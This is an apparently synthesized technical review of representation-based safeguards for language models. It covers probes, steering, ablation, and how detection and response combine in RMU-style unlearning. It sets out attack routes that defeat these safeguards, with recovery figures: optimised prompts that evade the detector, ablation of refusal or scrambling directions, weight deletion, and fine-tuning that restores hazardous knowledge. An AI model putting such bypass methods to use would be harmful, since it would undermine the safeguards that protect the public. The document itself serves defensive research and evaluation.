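# Separating detection from response in representation-based control of language models

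## Detectors, responses and what it means to separate them

Representation-based control is a group of methods for limiting what a language model does by reading or changing the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A text filter, by contrast, looks only at the words that go in and come out. A safeguard built on the model's internal numbers has to detect unwanted content and respond to it, by making the model refuse, turning those numbers to noise, or stopping the output. The share of harmful requests that still get an answer depends on both detection and response, so it can't be used alone to identify which one failed and therefore what to repair.

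### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

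h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. For example, in two dimensions, a vector that enters a layer as (1, 1) and receives (2, 2) from attention and (1, 4) from the MLP leaves as (4, 7). Real vectors are far longer. Google's small Gemma 2-2B model uses 2,304 numbers per token. The general term for these vectors is activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, so changing the vector along the way can change the text.

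Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. The usual recipe for finding one is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, averages the activations of each set at some layer, and subtracts:

v = mean of h on harmful prompts − mean of h on harmless prompts

Suppose the last token's activations are (4, 5) and (4, 7) for two harmful requests, and (0, 2) and (2, 2) for two harmless ones. The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. The calculations below use this shorter v unless otherwise noted.

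Not every concept behaves like this. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that a direction that works for refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal.

### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With v as the weights, the two harmful requests score 6.4 and 8.0 and the two harmless ones 1.6 and 2.8, so a threshold of 4.7, halfway between the class averages, sorts all four correctly. Researchers often grade such scores by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes began as a diagnostic tool, as *Building Production-Ready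 Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and have since become working safety monitors, partly because they reuse numbers the model has already computed and so add little computation.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs, by adding a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + a·v

Setting a = 5 moves the harmless request's vector from (2, 2) to (5, 6) and raises its score from 2.8 to 7.8, well within the harmful range. A negative a moves the vector in the opposite direction.

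Directional ablation removes whatever lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The harmful request at (4, 7) has a score h·v of 8, so the operation subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The same operation turns the harmless request at (0, 2) into (−0.96, 0.72). The two vectors were far apart and are now nearly identical. Both have a score of zero, so no later layer can distinguish them along v.

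### Why a reading does not show use

A probe with perfect accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to how probes are trained. Researchers train the probe on activations from an already trained model, without involving the model's own task.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers and returns their sum. It has three internal units: A holds the sum of the first two numbers, B holds the sum of all three, and C holds the last number. The output copies B and gives A and C a weight of zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on A always recovers the sum of the first two numbers, but changing A from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9.

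So the test has to be an intervention that changes the information and checks whether the behaviour changes too. Steering and ablation are both interventions of this kind, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used both to identify a refusal direction. Neither test is conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that if the behaviour survives ablation, the model may carry the same information somewhere else. If the behaviour changes under steering, the steering may have disturbed several features at once.

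*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction can detect a property perfectly and still fail to control the related behaviour. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of a country that does not exist. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two with an AUC of 1.000. The difference in means between the two sets also separated them perfectly, but steering along it reduced refusals and led the model to make up more answers. The direction that did produce refusals was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of −0.06. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its JSON in code fences, a single direction both detected the behaviour and switched it off, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. The angle between the detecting and controlling directions did not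 predict how steerable a behaviour was, so one has to test the intervention itself.

The split has a statistical reason. The best direction for detection gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within a class. Suppose that, for the original difference (3, 4), the variance within each class is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. The standard formula (Fisher's discriminant) divides each coordinate by its variance and gives (1/3, 4), which nearly ignores the first coordinate. This sorts requests well, but the harmful class is still centred three units further along that coordinate, so a push in this direction will not carry a vector to where harmful requests normally lie. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions ranging from Fisher's to the plain difference in means, in three models,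 holding the disturbance to neutral text fixed so that no direction could do better merely through a stronger push. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions nearer the difference in means than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Neither concept is harmfulness, but the statistical argument does not depend on the concept.

### Detector, link and response

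The detector is the part of a safeguard whose state depends on whether content is unwanted. It may be an explicit probe or something the model learned in training. The response is what the safeguard does once the detector fires. The link is the computation through which the detector's state causes the response.

In some safeguards, engineers build the detector and the response separately. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that reads activations while the model writes the first few tokens of its answer, and that halts the output if the answer is turning harmful. Ordinary program logic, which anyone can inspect, connects the probe to the halt. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), the two parts are only partly separate. A classifier sorts each prompt as harmful or harmless, and the system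 then adds a harmfulness direction to the activations or ablates it. The trigger is explicit, but the model's own layers have to turn the added direction into a refusal. The model still failed to refuse some prompts after the direction was added.

In other safeguards, a single training run produces the detector, the response and the link between them. The training objective of the unlearning method RMU includes no detector. It only trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and keep them unchanged elsewhere. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) nevertheless describes the resulting model as behaving roughly like the rule "if hazardous, inject noise". The circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which reroute the activations behind harmful output, also come from one training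 run. Nobody writes the link between detector and response in such models, and finding it takes the kind of intervention described above.

### Three senses of "separate"

The weakest claim is that detection and response can be measured separately, with a failure rate for each. Sometimes this can be done from text alone. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark of requests that could serve good or bad ends, takes prompts that drew an unsafe response, shows the model each prompt again without that response, and asks it whether an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal would be appropriate. Choosing the unrestricted answer counts as a detection failure, while choosing either cautious option counts as a response failure, because the model could identify the need for caution but had not acted on it. Models with similar safety rates failed for different reasons. A clear weakness of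 the method is that asking directly about the right strategy may prompt the model to recognize something it missed the first time.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, uses a judge to mark each response separately on whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it refuses. A response that shows awareness is classed as a genuine refusal if it refuses and as informed compliance if it doesn't. The most useful category is the blind refusal, in which the model refuses without showing awareness of the hazard, because a plain count of refusals would score it as a success.

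Activations give a more direct measurement, but they can also mislead. Aziz and colleagues found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten widely used languages to 43.9% in six languages with little text online, including Yoruba and Khmer. A harmfulness direction taken from the ten still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages they tested. But harmful prompts in the six languages also scored lower overall, which AUC does not show because it measures only ranking. If harmful prompts in some language score 4.0 and harmless ones 1.0, the AUC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 4.7 catches none of the harmful prompts. The paper's title calls the missed refusals action failures, but a harmfulness score too low to trigger the usual refusal could equally count as a partial failure of detection.

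Replacement is a stronger claim, that a developer can swap one part and keep the other. This is easy with a probe and some program logic, since the developer can keep the probe and change the response from stopping the output to sending the request to a human reviewer. Inside a trained model, replacement can be impossible along a given direction even when measurement works well. For example, ablating the harmfulness direction of Aziz and colleagues at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B cut refusal of harmful requests to almost nothing, but the same operation sets the harmfulness score to zero. Removing the response this way therefore also removes that reading of harmfulness. Separately built parts can interfere too, since steering at an early layer changes what a probe reads at a later layer.

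The strongest claim is that a developer can make either the detector or the response robust against attack without changing the other, and that the gain holds. Being able to replace either part easily does not guarantee this. A probe works on activations that the model computes from the attacker's text, so a wording that keeps the probe's score below its threshold will not trigger a response, whichever response the developer has chosen.

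### How the two failure rates combine

Let m be the detector's miss rate, the share of harmful requests on which it does not fire. Let r be the rate at which the response fails once the detector has fired, for example because the steering was too weak to bring about a refusal. A harmful request gets through if the detector misses it, or if the detector catches it and the response then fails:

P(fail) = m + (1 − m)·r

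With m at 5% and r at 10%, that is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how differently the two parts can fail.

| Situation | m | r | P(fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Attack on the detector | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| Attack on the response | 5% | 70% | 71.5% |
| Perfect response, no attack | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Perfect response, attack on the detector | 60% | 0% | 60% |

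An observer who saw only a failure rate of 64% or 71.5% could hardly tell whether the detector or the response had failed, but the remedy depends on which one did. Against the attack on the response, a detector that never missed would reduce failures only from 71.5% to 70%. A perfect response would still leave a failure rate of m, because the requests that the detector never flagged would go through even if an instant shutdown replaced the polite refusal.

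The formula assumes that every undetected harmful request gets a harmful answer. In practice, a model may lack the knowledge to help, or may refuse without detecting the harm, and then the formula overstates the danger. The formula also defines r only over requests the detector catches. A tester who manually switches the detector on for every request and counts failed responses measures something slightly different, because the requests a detector catches on its own may be the blatant ones.

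An attack that raises both m and r is more serious, and it is quite possible when the detector and response depend on the same activations. If one attack raised m to 60% and r to 70%, the formula would give 88%, far worse than either part's own test suggested. That figure assumes that r stays at 70% among the requests still detected under that attack, which only a test of the whole safeguard can check. Robotics has the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of that field, notes that a shared failure can compromise several safeguards at once and calls for tests of both the parts and the assembled system.

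### What an attacker can reach, and what harmless users pay

How far someone can shift m or r depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, an attacker can only write prompts and read outputs. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) treats this as the normal situation for commercial services, and contrasts it with white-box access to openly released models, which an attacker can run locally and modify at will. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) divides attacks that use deeper access into those that alter a model's hidden activations and those that change its weights by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a small number of examples.

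How an attacker can target the detector and the response depends on the attacker's level of access. An attacker who controls only the text has to influence both through the same wording. One who can alter activations may suppress the response and leave the detector working. One who has the weights can run the model without any external probe, however low the probe's miss rate. A safeguard built into the weights stays in place when they are copied, though further training may undo it.

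An attacker's knowledge of a defence is separate from their access to the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists what attackers know separately from what they control. It classes adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, as white-box because they presuppose knowledge of the defence. But an attacker limited to text can also learn or guess that a probe is in place. A low failure rate against attackers who didn't know about the defence is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against attackers who do.

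P(fail) does not count refusals of harmless requests, so a safeguard that refuses everything has a P(fail) of zero. In the two-dimensional example, lowering the threshold from 4.7 to 2.5 would catch harmful requests with lower scores but also flag the harmless request that scores 2.8. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines this problem with pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in purpose, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised incident response. Even if every harmful request scores above its harmless partner, some may score below harmless requests in other pairs, and then no single threshold separates all the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

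False alarms are a bigger problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 999 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten flagged requests are harmless.

Studies therefore need to measure two rates, refusal of harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues subtract the second from the first. In the six low-resource languages, their own method scored 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for a rival method, CAST, which refused too few harmful requests, and 6.8 for another, AdaSteer, which refused too many harmless ones. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Scrambling the activations turns a good answer into gibberish, whereas a second check may only delay the answer briefly, so a threshold that suits one response can be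 wrong for another.

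## Unlearning by scrambling activations

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. It grew out of privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. In 2024 safety researchers applied it to knowledge useful for making weapons, reasoning that nobody can trick a model into revealing something it doesn't know. On its project page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", whereas refusal training only suppresses it. Later work on the project's method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), found that much of its effect is closer to suppression, with the model detecting hazardous text and scrambling its own activations.

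### The benchmark and the two losses

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with a test for it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as its precursors or components, so that publishing the questions would add little risk. Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to check that a model keeps its general knowledge.

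RMU needs a forget set and a retain set. The forget set holds texts on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Before training, the developer draws a random vector u of length 1 and picks a large number c, and both then stay fixed. Training compares activations at one chosen layer. If h is the original model's activation for a token and h′ is the activation of the model in training, the losses are:

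forget loss = average of ‖h′ − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens

retain loss = average of ‖h′ − h‖² over retain-set tokens

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The double bars with the exponent stand for squared distance, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. At each step, the developer runs a batch from each set through the model and adjusts weights in only three layers to lower the total loss. The forget loss pulls activations on hazardous text towards the distant point c·u, while the retain loss keeps activations on other text where they were.

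The two harmful requests from the earlier example are at (4, 5) and (4, 7). If u is (0.8, −0.6) and c is 20, the target is (16, −12), and the squared distances to it are 433 and 505, which average 469. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows that this loss is always the sum of two parts, the squared distance from the average activation to the target and the spread of the activations around their average. Here the average activation is (4, 6), so the first part is 468 and the spread is only 1. If training eliminated both parts, all forget-set tokens would end up with the same vector and later layers could not distinguish between them. But with a target this far away, adding the same large vector to every hazardous activation removes nearly all of the loss.

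The vector u has no meaning. RMU's predecessor, CUT, pushed activations along a direction from "expert" to "novice", which its developers computed from prompts telling the model that it was one or the other at some topic. In April 2024 they switched to the simpler method and reported similar performance, according to the code notes that Ecosyste.ms mirrors. So the content of the response seems to matter little for forgetting, though it can affect other behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes variants that shift forget-set activations relative to a chosen concept direction. The resulting models forget the material but also pick up side behaviours that depend on the concept.

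RMU worked well by the measures of 2024. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The biology score of the larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on half of the WMDP questions to test whether the unlearned models' activations still held the right answers to the other half. The probes did barely better than chance at every layer. They then attacked Yi-34B with an automated search for prompts that break a safeguard, using only one question from each domain. The search broke the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

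### Where the detector comes from

Neither loss includes a term for detection, but training still produces a detector, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the activation is 4 for hazardous text and 1 for other text, and the target is 20. If the model shifts every activation by the same amount b, the forget loss is (16 − b)² and the retain loss is b². With α at 1, the lowest total loss is 128, at b = 8. A larger α would only make this uniform shift smaller. If the model instead shifts hazardous text by 16 and leaves other text unchanged, the total loss is zero. Training therefore favors any computation that distinguishes the two sets, and a large model already has many such computations.

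Training rewards the model for distinguishing the forget set from the retain set, which is different from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved the model's knowledge of college biology and college computer science but removed much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones. They had also collected retain sets on biology and computing, which could have marked the boundary more finely, but they chose Wikitext because RMU performed better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set. Similar texts could reteach the model what it was supposed to lose.

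Shkabrii and colleagues tested a still finer boundary between what to forget and what to keep. They taught a small model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then used RMU to remove the occupations of 256 of them. Accuracy on those people's majors fell from 99% to 19%, even though the majors were in the retain set. Two explanations could fit this result. The detector may fire on a person's name, which appears in both kinds of question, or it may fire correctly but the response, by pulling activations to one point, wipes out whatever identifies the person. Their own method, which makes the activations uninformative about the forgotten words without moving them to a common point, left accuracy on the majors at 97%.

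### Removing the injected vector

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note by Arditi and Chughtai on a few days' work, compares Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues released. They ran both models on the same hazardous prompts and found that the last token's activations diverged sharply from the start of layer 8, where the length of the RMU model's activations also jumped. This is expected, because the developers had applied the losses to the output of layer 7, which is the input to layer 8. RMU therefore makes the model add a large vector to the residual stream in hazardous contexts and changes little in other contexts.

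One plausible reason the added vector is so disruptive is that transformers like this one rescale each vector to a standard size before a block processes it. If the original content has length 3 and the added vector has length 40 at right angles to it, the content makes up only about 7% of the rescaled vector's length. The content is still there, but later layers receive it at a fraction of its normal strength.

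If that is how RMU works, removing the injected vector should undo much of its effect. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the vector's direction as the difference in means between the two models on the same hazardous prompts. They estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then removed both by directional ablation, which made the model coherent again. On the WMDP questions, ablation recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost in biology and about 45% of that lost in cybersecurity. Based on the scores that Li and colleagues published, that is an accuracy of roughly 54% in biology, compared with 31.2% after unlearning and 63.7% before it, and roughly 35% in cybersecurity.

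Arditi and Chughtai call the recovered part shallow, because the knowledge was still in the model and the injected vector had only covered it up. They call the rest deep, because clearing the vector did not bring it back. In one example, they asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular drug. The original model named one, while the RMU model produced little but the word "The" and blank lines. After ablation, the RMU model wrote a fluent sentence that wrongly denied any such mutation was known.

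Their work also suggests another explanation for the probes' earlier failure, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. A probe can find only what the model has computed, and the injected vector disrupts the computation that would produce the answer. So the probes could fail on every layer while the weights still held most of the knowledge.

For the deeper part, Arditi and Chughtai propose a mechanism that would also identify the detector. Each neuron in an MLP block has input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which determine the vector it adds to the residual stream. RMU's code changes only the output weights. Suppose a neuron fires with strength 2 on virology text and doesn't fire on recipes. If training changes its output vector to (8, −6), the neuron adds (16, −12) to every virology token and nothing to the recipes. The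 original model's neurons would then be the detector, and training would only have to change their output vectors. This would also explain the deeper loss, because the change would remove whatever those neurons used to contribute to answers about virology.

They tried to check this directly, but the results were inconclusive. RMU also changes three layers, so neurons in the second and third receive vectors that the first has already altered, and they may fire differently even though their input weights are unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, detection and response are very closely tied, because the same neuron does both and its output weights link them. A developer could still change the response by rewriting the output weights. But making the detector better at distinguishing virology homework from weapons research would require changing when neurons fire, and RMU doesn't change the input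 weights that determine this.

### The same test on other models

In 2026 an independent project repeated the ablation on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method. RMU had lowered the biology score from 73.2% to 28.0%, and ablation raised it to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the loss. For a variant of RMU, ablation recovered 61%. Ablating random directions had no comparable effect, and general knowledge stayed level, so the recovery was not a generic effect of disturbing the model.

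Outside the RMU family, the results were weaker. A model trained to say it doesn't know regained only 19%. A model trained with NPO, which makes the forget-set answers less probable, regained 64%, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its higher multiple-choice score is little evidence of what a user could learn from it. Two other methods showed no confirmed recovery.

The project also tested whether refusal was hiding the knowledge. In the RMU variant, the only model where this test worked properly, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 98% to zero but did not change the biology score. So in that model the scrambling is a separate response from refusal, and an attacker who disables refusal does not remove it.

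The project also examined the explanations the models wrote for their answers. For RMU, only 40% of the explanations supported the correct option on questions whose answer changed after the intervention. Most of the others contradicted the chosen option or made no sense. But 37% of the explanations had the same problem on questions the model got right both before and after the intervention, so some of the incoherence comes from the unlearned model itself. The multiple-choice score therefore overstates how much usable knowledge ablation restores, though it's hard to say by how much.

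### Harmless questions that set off the response

A detector that fires on traces of the forget set should also fire when those traces appear in harmless questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), by Dang and colleagues, treats this as a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a trigger word appears. RMU involves no attacker, but its training has the same structure, with the forget set's tokens as the trigger and scrambled activations as the result. A single forget-set token in a harmless question can be enough to scramble the model's activations.

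A first-order approximation illustrates how their analysis predicts the severity of the damage. If the trigger shifts an activation by δ, the output shifts by about J·δ, where J measures how sensitive the later layers are to that activation. A longer injected vector therefore does more damage to harmless questions as well as to hazardous ones. Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds small random noise to the retain-side activations during unlearning so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. This is meant to make false alarms less harmful, but it doesn't make the detector better at distinguishing harmless questions from hazardous ones.

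Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA$^2$*, found much the same with longer contexts. An RMU version of Zephyr answered correctly when asked which pigment makes plants green, but wrote gibberish when a preface about a biosecurity review came before the question. On ordinary MMLU questions, the RMU model scored 56.5%, close to the original's 58.1%. When a WMDP question preceded each MMLU question, the original scored 55.9% and the RMU model 29.5%, only a little above guessing. Checking only ordinary MMLU scores would have missed almost all of this drop.

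The damage from these false alarms depends on the response, which Ling and colleagues changed. Their method, RA², moves forget-set activations towards nearby activations from ordinary text, whereas RMU moves them towards a distant random point. When the WMDP question came first, accuracy on the harmless question was 42.2% with RA², up from 29.5% with RMU, while the biology score barely changed (29.8% compared with 28.6%). In a tighter comparison, they kept RA² and reversed only the direction of the push, moving activations away from ordinary text. The biology score stayed at about 29%, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 43.0% to 24.0%.

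This is good evidence that a developer can make the response less destructive without giving up forgetting, at least when tested with direct questions. It doesn't show that the detector stayed the same, because each version had its own training run, which may have produced a slightly different detector.

### How much knowledge returns, and to whom

Li and colleagues developed RMU for companies that keep their weights private. In a comment on the ablation result, one of them wrote that the paper focused on attackers who can fine-tune a model through a company's interface before the company applies unlearning. The commenter also asked whether RMU still counted as unlearning or was closer to a robust kind of refusal, and suggested that "circuit breaking", the name of a later method that grew out of RMU, might fit better. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), behavioural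 suppression holds up against people who can only write ordinary prompts, while true forgetting would have to hold up even against people who have the weights.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested how far down that scale RMU's protection reaches. They assumed white-box access to the unlearned Zephyr and access to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions on the same topics using DPO, a standard safety-training method. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

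| Test | What the attacker uses | RMU | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Text | 29.9% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | Activations | 31.8% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | Text, once found with white-box access | 53.9% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | Weights | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | Weights | 62.4% | 57.3% |
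| Removing directions at every layer | Activations | 64.7% | 50.7% |

RMU did better than refusal training against only one of these attacks, the reading of intermediate layers. This agrees with the earlier probe results and has the same explanation. All the other attacks recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained model.

The attacks target different parts of the safeguard. Łucki and colleagues designed the optimised text to stop the model from recognising the hazardous topic, because the scrambling persists once the model has recognised it. The text therefore attacks the detector and raises the miss rate m. Removing directions lets the detector fire but cancels the response, so it raises the response's failure rate r. Deleting weights is harder to classify, because the deleted weights, which made up 0.9% of the model, could belong to both the detector and the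 response if the neuron hypothesis is right.

In Łucki and colleagues' comparison, Arditi and Chughtai's simpler ablation reached 54.2%, while removing a separate direction at each layer reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model. For multiple-choice questions in biology, then, the "deep" part of RMU seems to have been mostly scrambling that the simpler ablation missed. The weights still contained the facts, or at least enough of them to pick the right option.

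### Whether recovery tests teach the answers

That last inference assumes the tests only uncover knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that some tests may supply that knowledge themselves. Their first argument is that the optimised text placed before the question could, in principle, contain the answers. The text is 100 tokens long, and with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens it can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits.

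This shows what would fit into the text, but not what is in it. Łucki and colleagues had optimised it on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. But the search also used the original model, which can answer the other questions, so those answers might have leaked into the text. Feng and colleagues support their argument with an experiment suggesting that such a leak is possible. They trained a small model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a piece of text on that model using seven questions. When they placed the text before the questions and gave them to the same model without this training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

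They raise a similar doubt about fine-tuning. They trained a model on questions about some of the invented authors in a popular unlearning benchmark released after the model. The model's accuracy also improved on held-out questions from that benchmark, although it had never been trained on the answers. It had presumably learned regularities in how the questions were written. An evaluator who saw such a gain after unlearning would mistake it for recovered knowledge. The same could happen with WMDP, but this experiment doesn't test that.

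A recovered score is better evidence of hidden knowledge if the attacker's training texts couldn't have taught that knowledge. In Łucki and colleagues' own table, the 62.4% comes from training on five forget-set samples, which could have taught the model something relevant. Feng and colleagues cite it as the result of five retain-set samples, but training on ten retain-set samples gave nearly the same score, 61.6%. The 2026 project that repeated the ablation test provides stronger evidence. It fine-tuned the RMU version of Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, within four points of the original. School mathematics can't teach virology, and the model's general-knowledge score fell slightly over the same training, so it didn't simply get better at exams.

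The objection about answer format is harder to dismiss. The optimised text raised the score to 53.9% when the evaluator took the most probable letter from A to D as the model's answer, but the score was 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Łucki and colleagues had similarly found that the text often produced a model that could converse but was confidently wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to limit how much information a test can feed into the model and to measure answers in the form that users would see.

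The mathematics result and the ablations are strong evidence that RMU leaves enough knowledge in the weights to choose correct answers, because neither supplies any biology. The optimised text is weaker evidence of this, although it still shows that text alone can get past the detector. A multiple-choice score can't measure how much of the stored knowledge would help someone who wants written instructions. The formula for P(fail) has a related gap, because an attacker whose request gets past the detector, or past a failed response, may still get a fluent wrong answer.

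### Making relearning harder

Retraining brings knowledge back so quickly that researchers have started to ask what it reverses. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions along which activations vary most across texts, which they call dominant components. Unlearning mostly changes activations along these directions, and relearning mostly changes them back. Their analysis gives an approximate formula for how much of the change along a direction an attacker reverses:

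share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, T is the number of training steps and k is a constant. If k·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, the attacker reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, that product is 0.03 and the attacker reverses about 3%. To make the change harder to reverse, Xiao and colleagues concentrate the unlearning on the minor directions by removing the dominant components from the activations before computing the loss.

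Their test partly addresses the objection that relearning teaches the answers. They unlearn the whole forget set, retrain the model on 80% of it and measure accuracy on the other 20%, which they chose to overlap as little as possible with the rest. The table gives their results for cybersecurity on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 57.6%. CIR, an earlier technique, filters the weight updates during unlearning. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of MLP blocks unlike the original outputs, without using a random target.

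| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR and minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The change did almost nothing for RMU on its own, but the two techniques together helped much more than either did alone. The best result came from dropping RMU's random target. That combination kept MMLU accuracy at 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model and 52.8% for plain RMU in the same experiment, so the extra resistance came with little loss of general knowledge.

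A low score after relearning shows only that this attacker could not recover the knowledge with this amount of training, and the knowledge may still be in the weights. Xiao and colleagues focus on retraining and leave broader tests against run-time jailbreaks to future work. A well-chosen piece of text defeated RMU's detector, and a model that resists retraining could have the same weakness.

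## Unlearning with a gate or a redirected answer

RMU does not explicitly train a detector, but its training produces one. The same seems to happen with unlearning methods that try to reverse the original training. Some newer methods make the detector a separate component, called a gate, which switches the response on. Others still let training produce the detector but change the response, so that the model gives a coherent answer instead of gibberish.

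### Recognition after gradient ascent

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the training texts more probable. Gradient ascent makes the texts in the forget set less probable, to try to cancel what the model learned from them. If that worked, the model should treat those texts like texts it had never seen.

Ren, Dai and colleagues, in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral on the answers to a forget set and a retain set, and kept a third set unseen. They then used one of two methods to make the models unlearn the forget set: NPO, or gradient difference (GD), which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Before unlearning, the models' internal vectors for all three sets overlapped when plotted in two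 dimensions. Afterwards, the vectors for the forget set lay far from those for the other two sets. If the models had just lost the material, the forget-set vectors should have been among those for the unseen questions.

To quantify this, they divided the distances within the forget and retain sets by the distance between the two sets, so a low ratio means the sets are well separated. They compared this ratio with ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer that the model still reproduces in the right order.

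| Model and method | Separation ratio | Forget-set answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GD | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Llama, GD | 0.45 | 0.016 |
| Mistral, NPO | 1.72 | 0.127 |
| Llama, NPO | 3.21 | 0.197 |

The better a model separated the forget set, the less of it the model reproduced. But there are only four cases, and the displacement may be part of the response rather than the detector, because the vectors come from a model in which both are already active.

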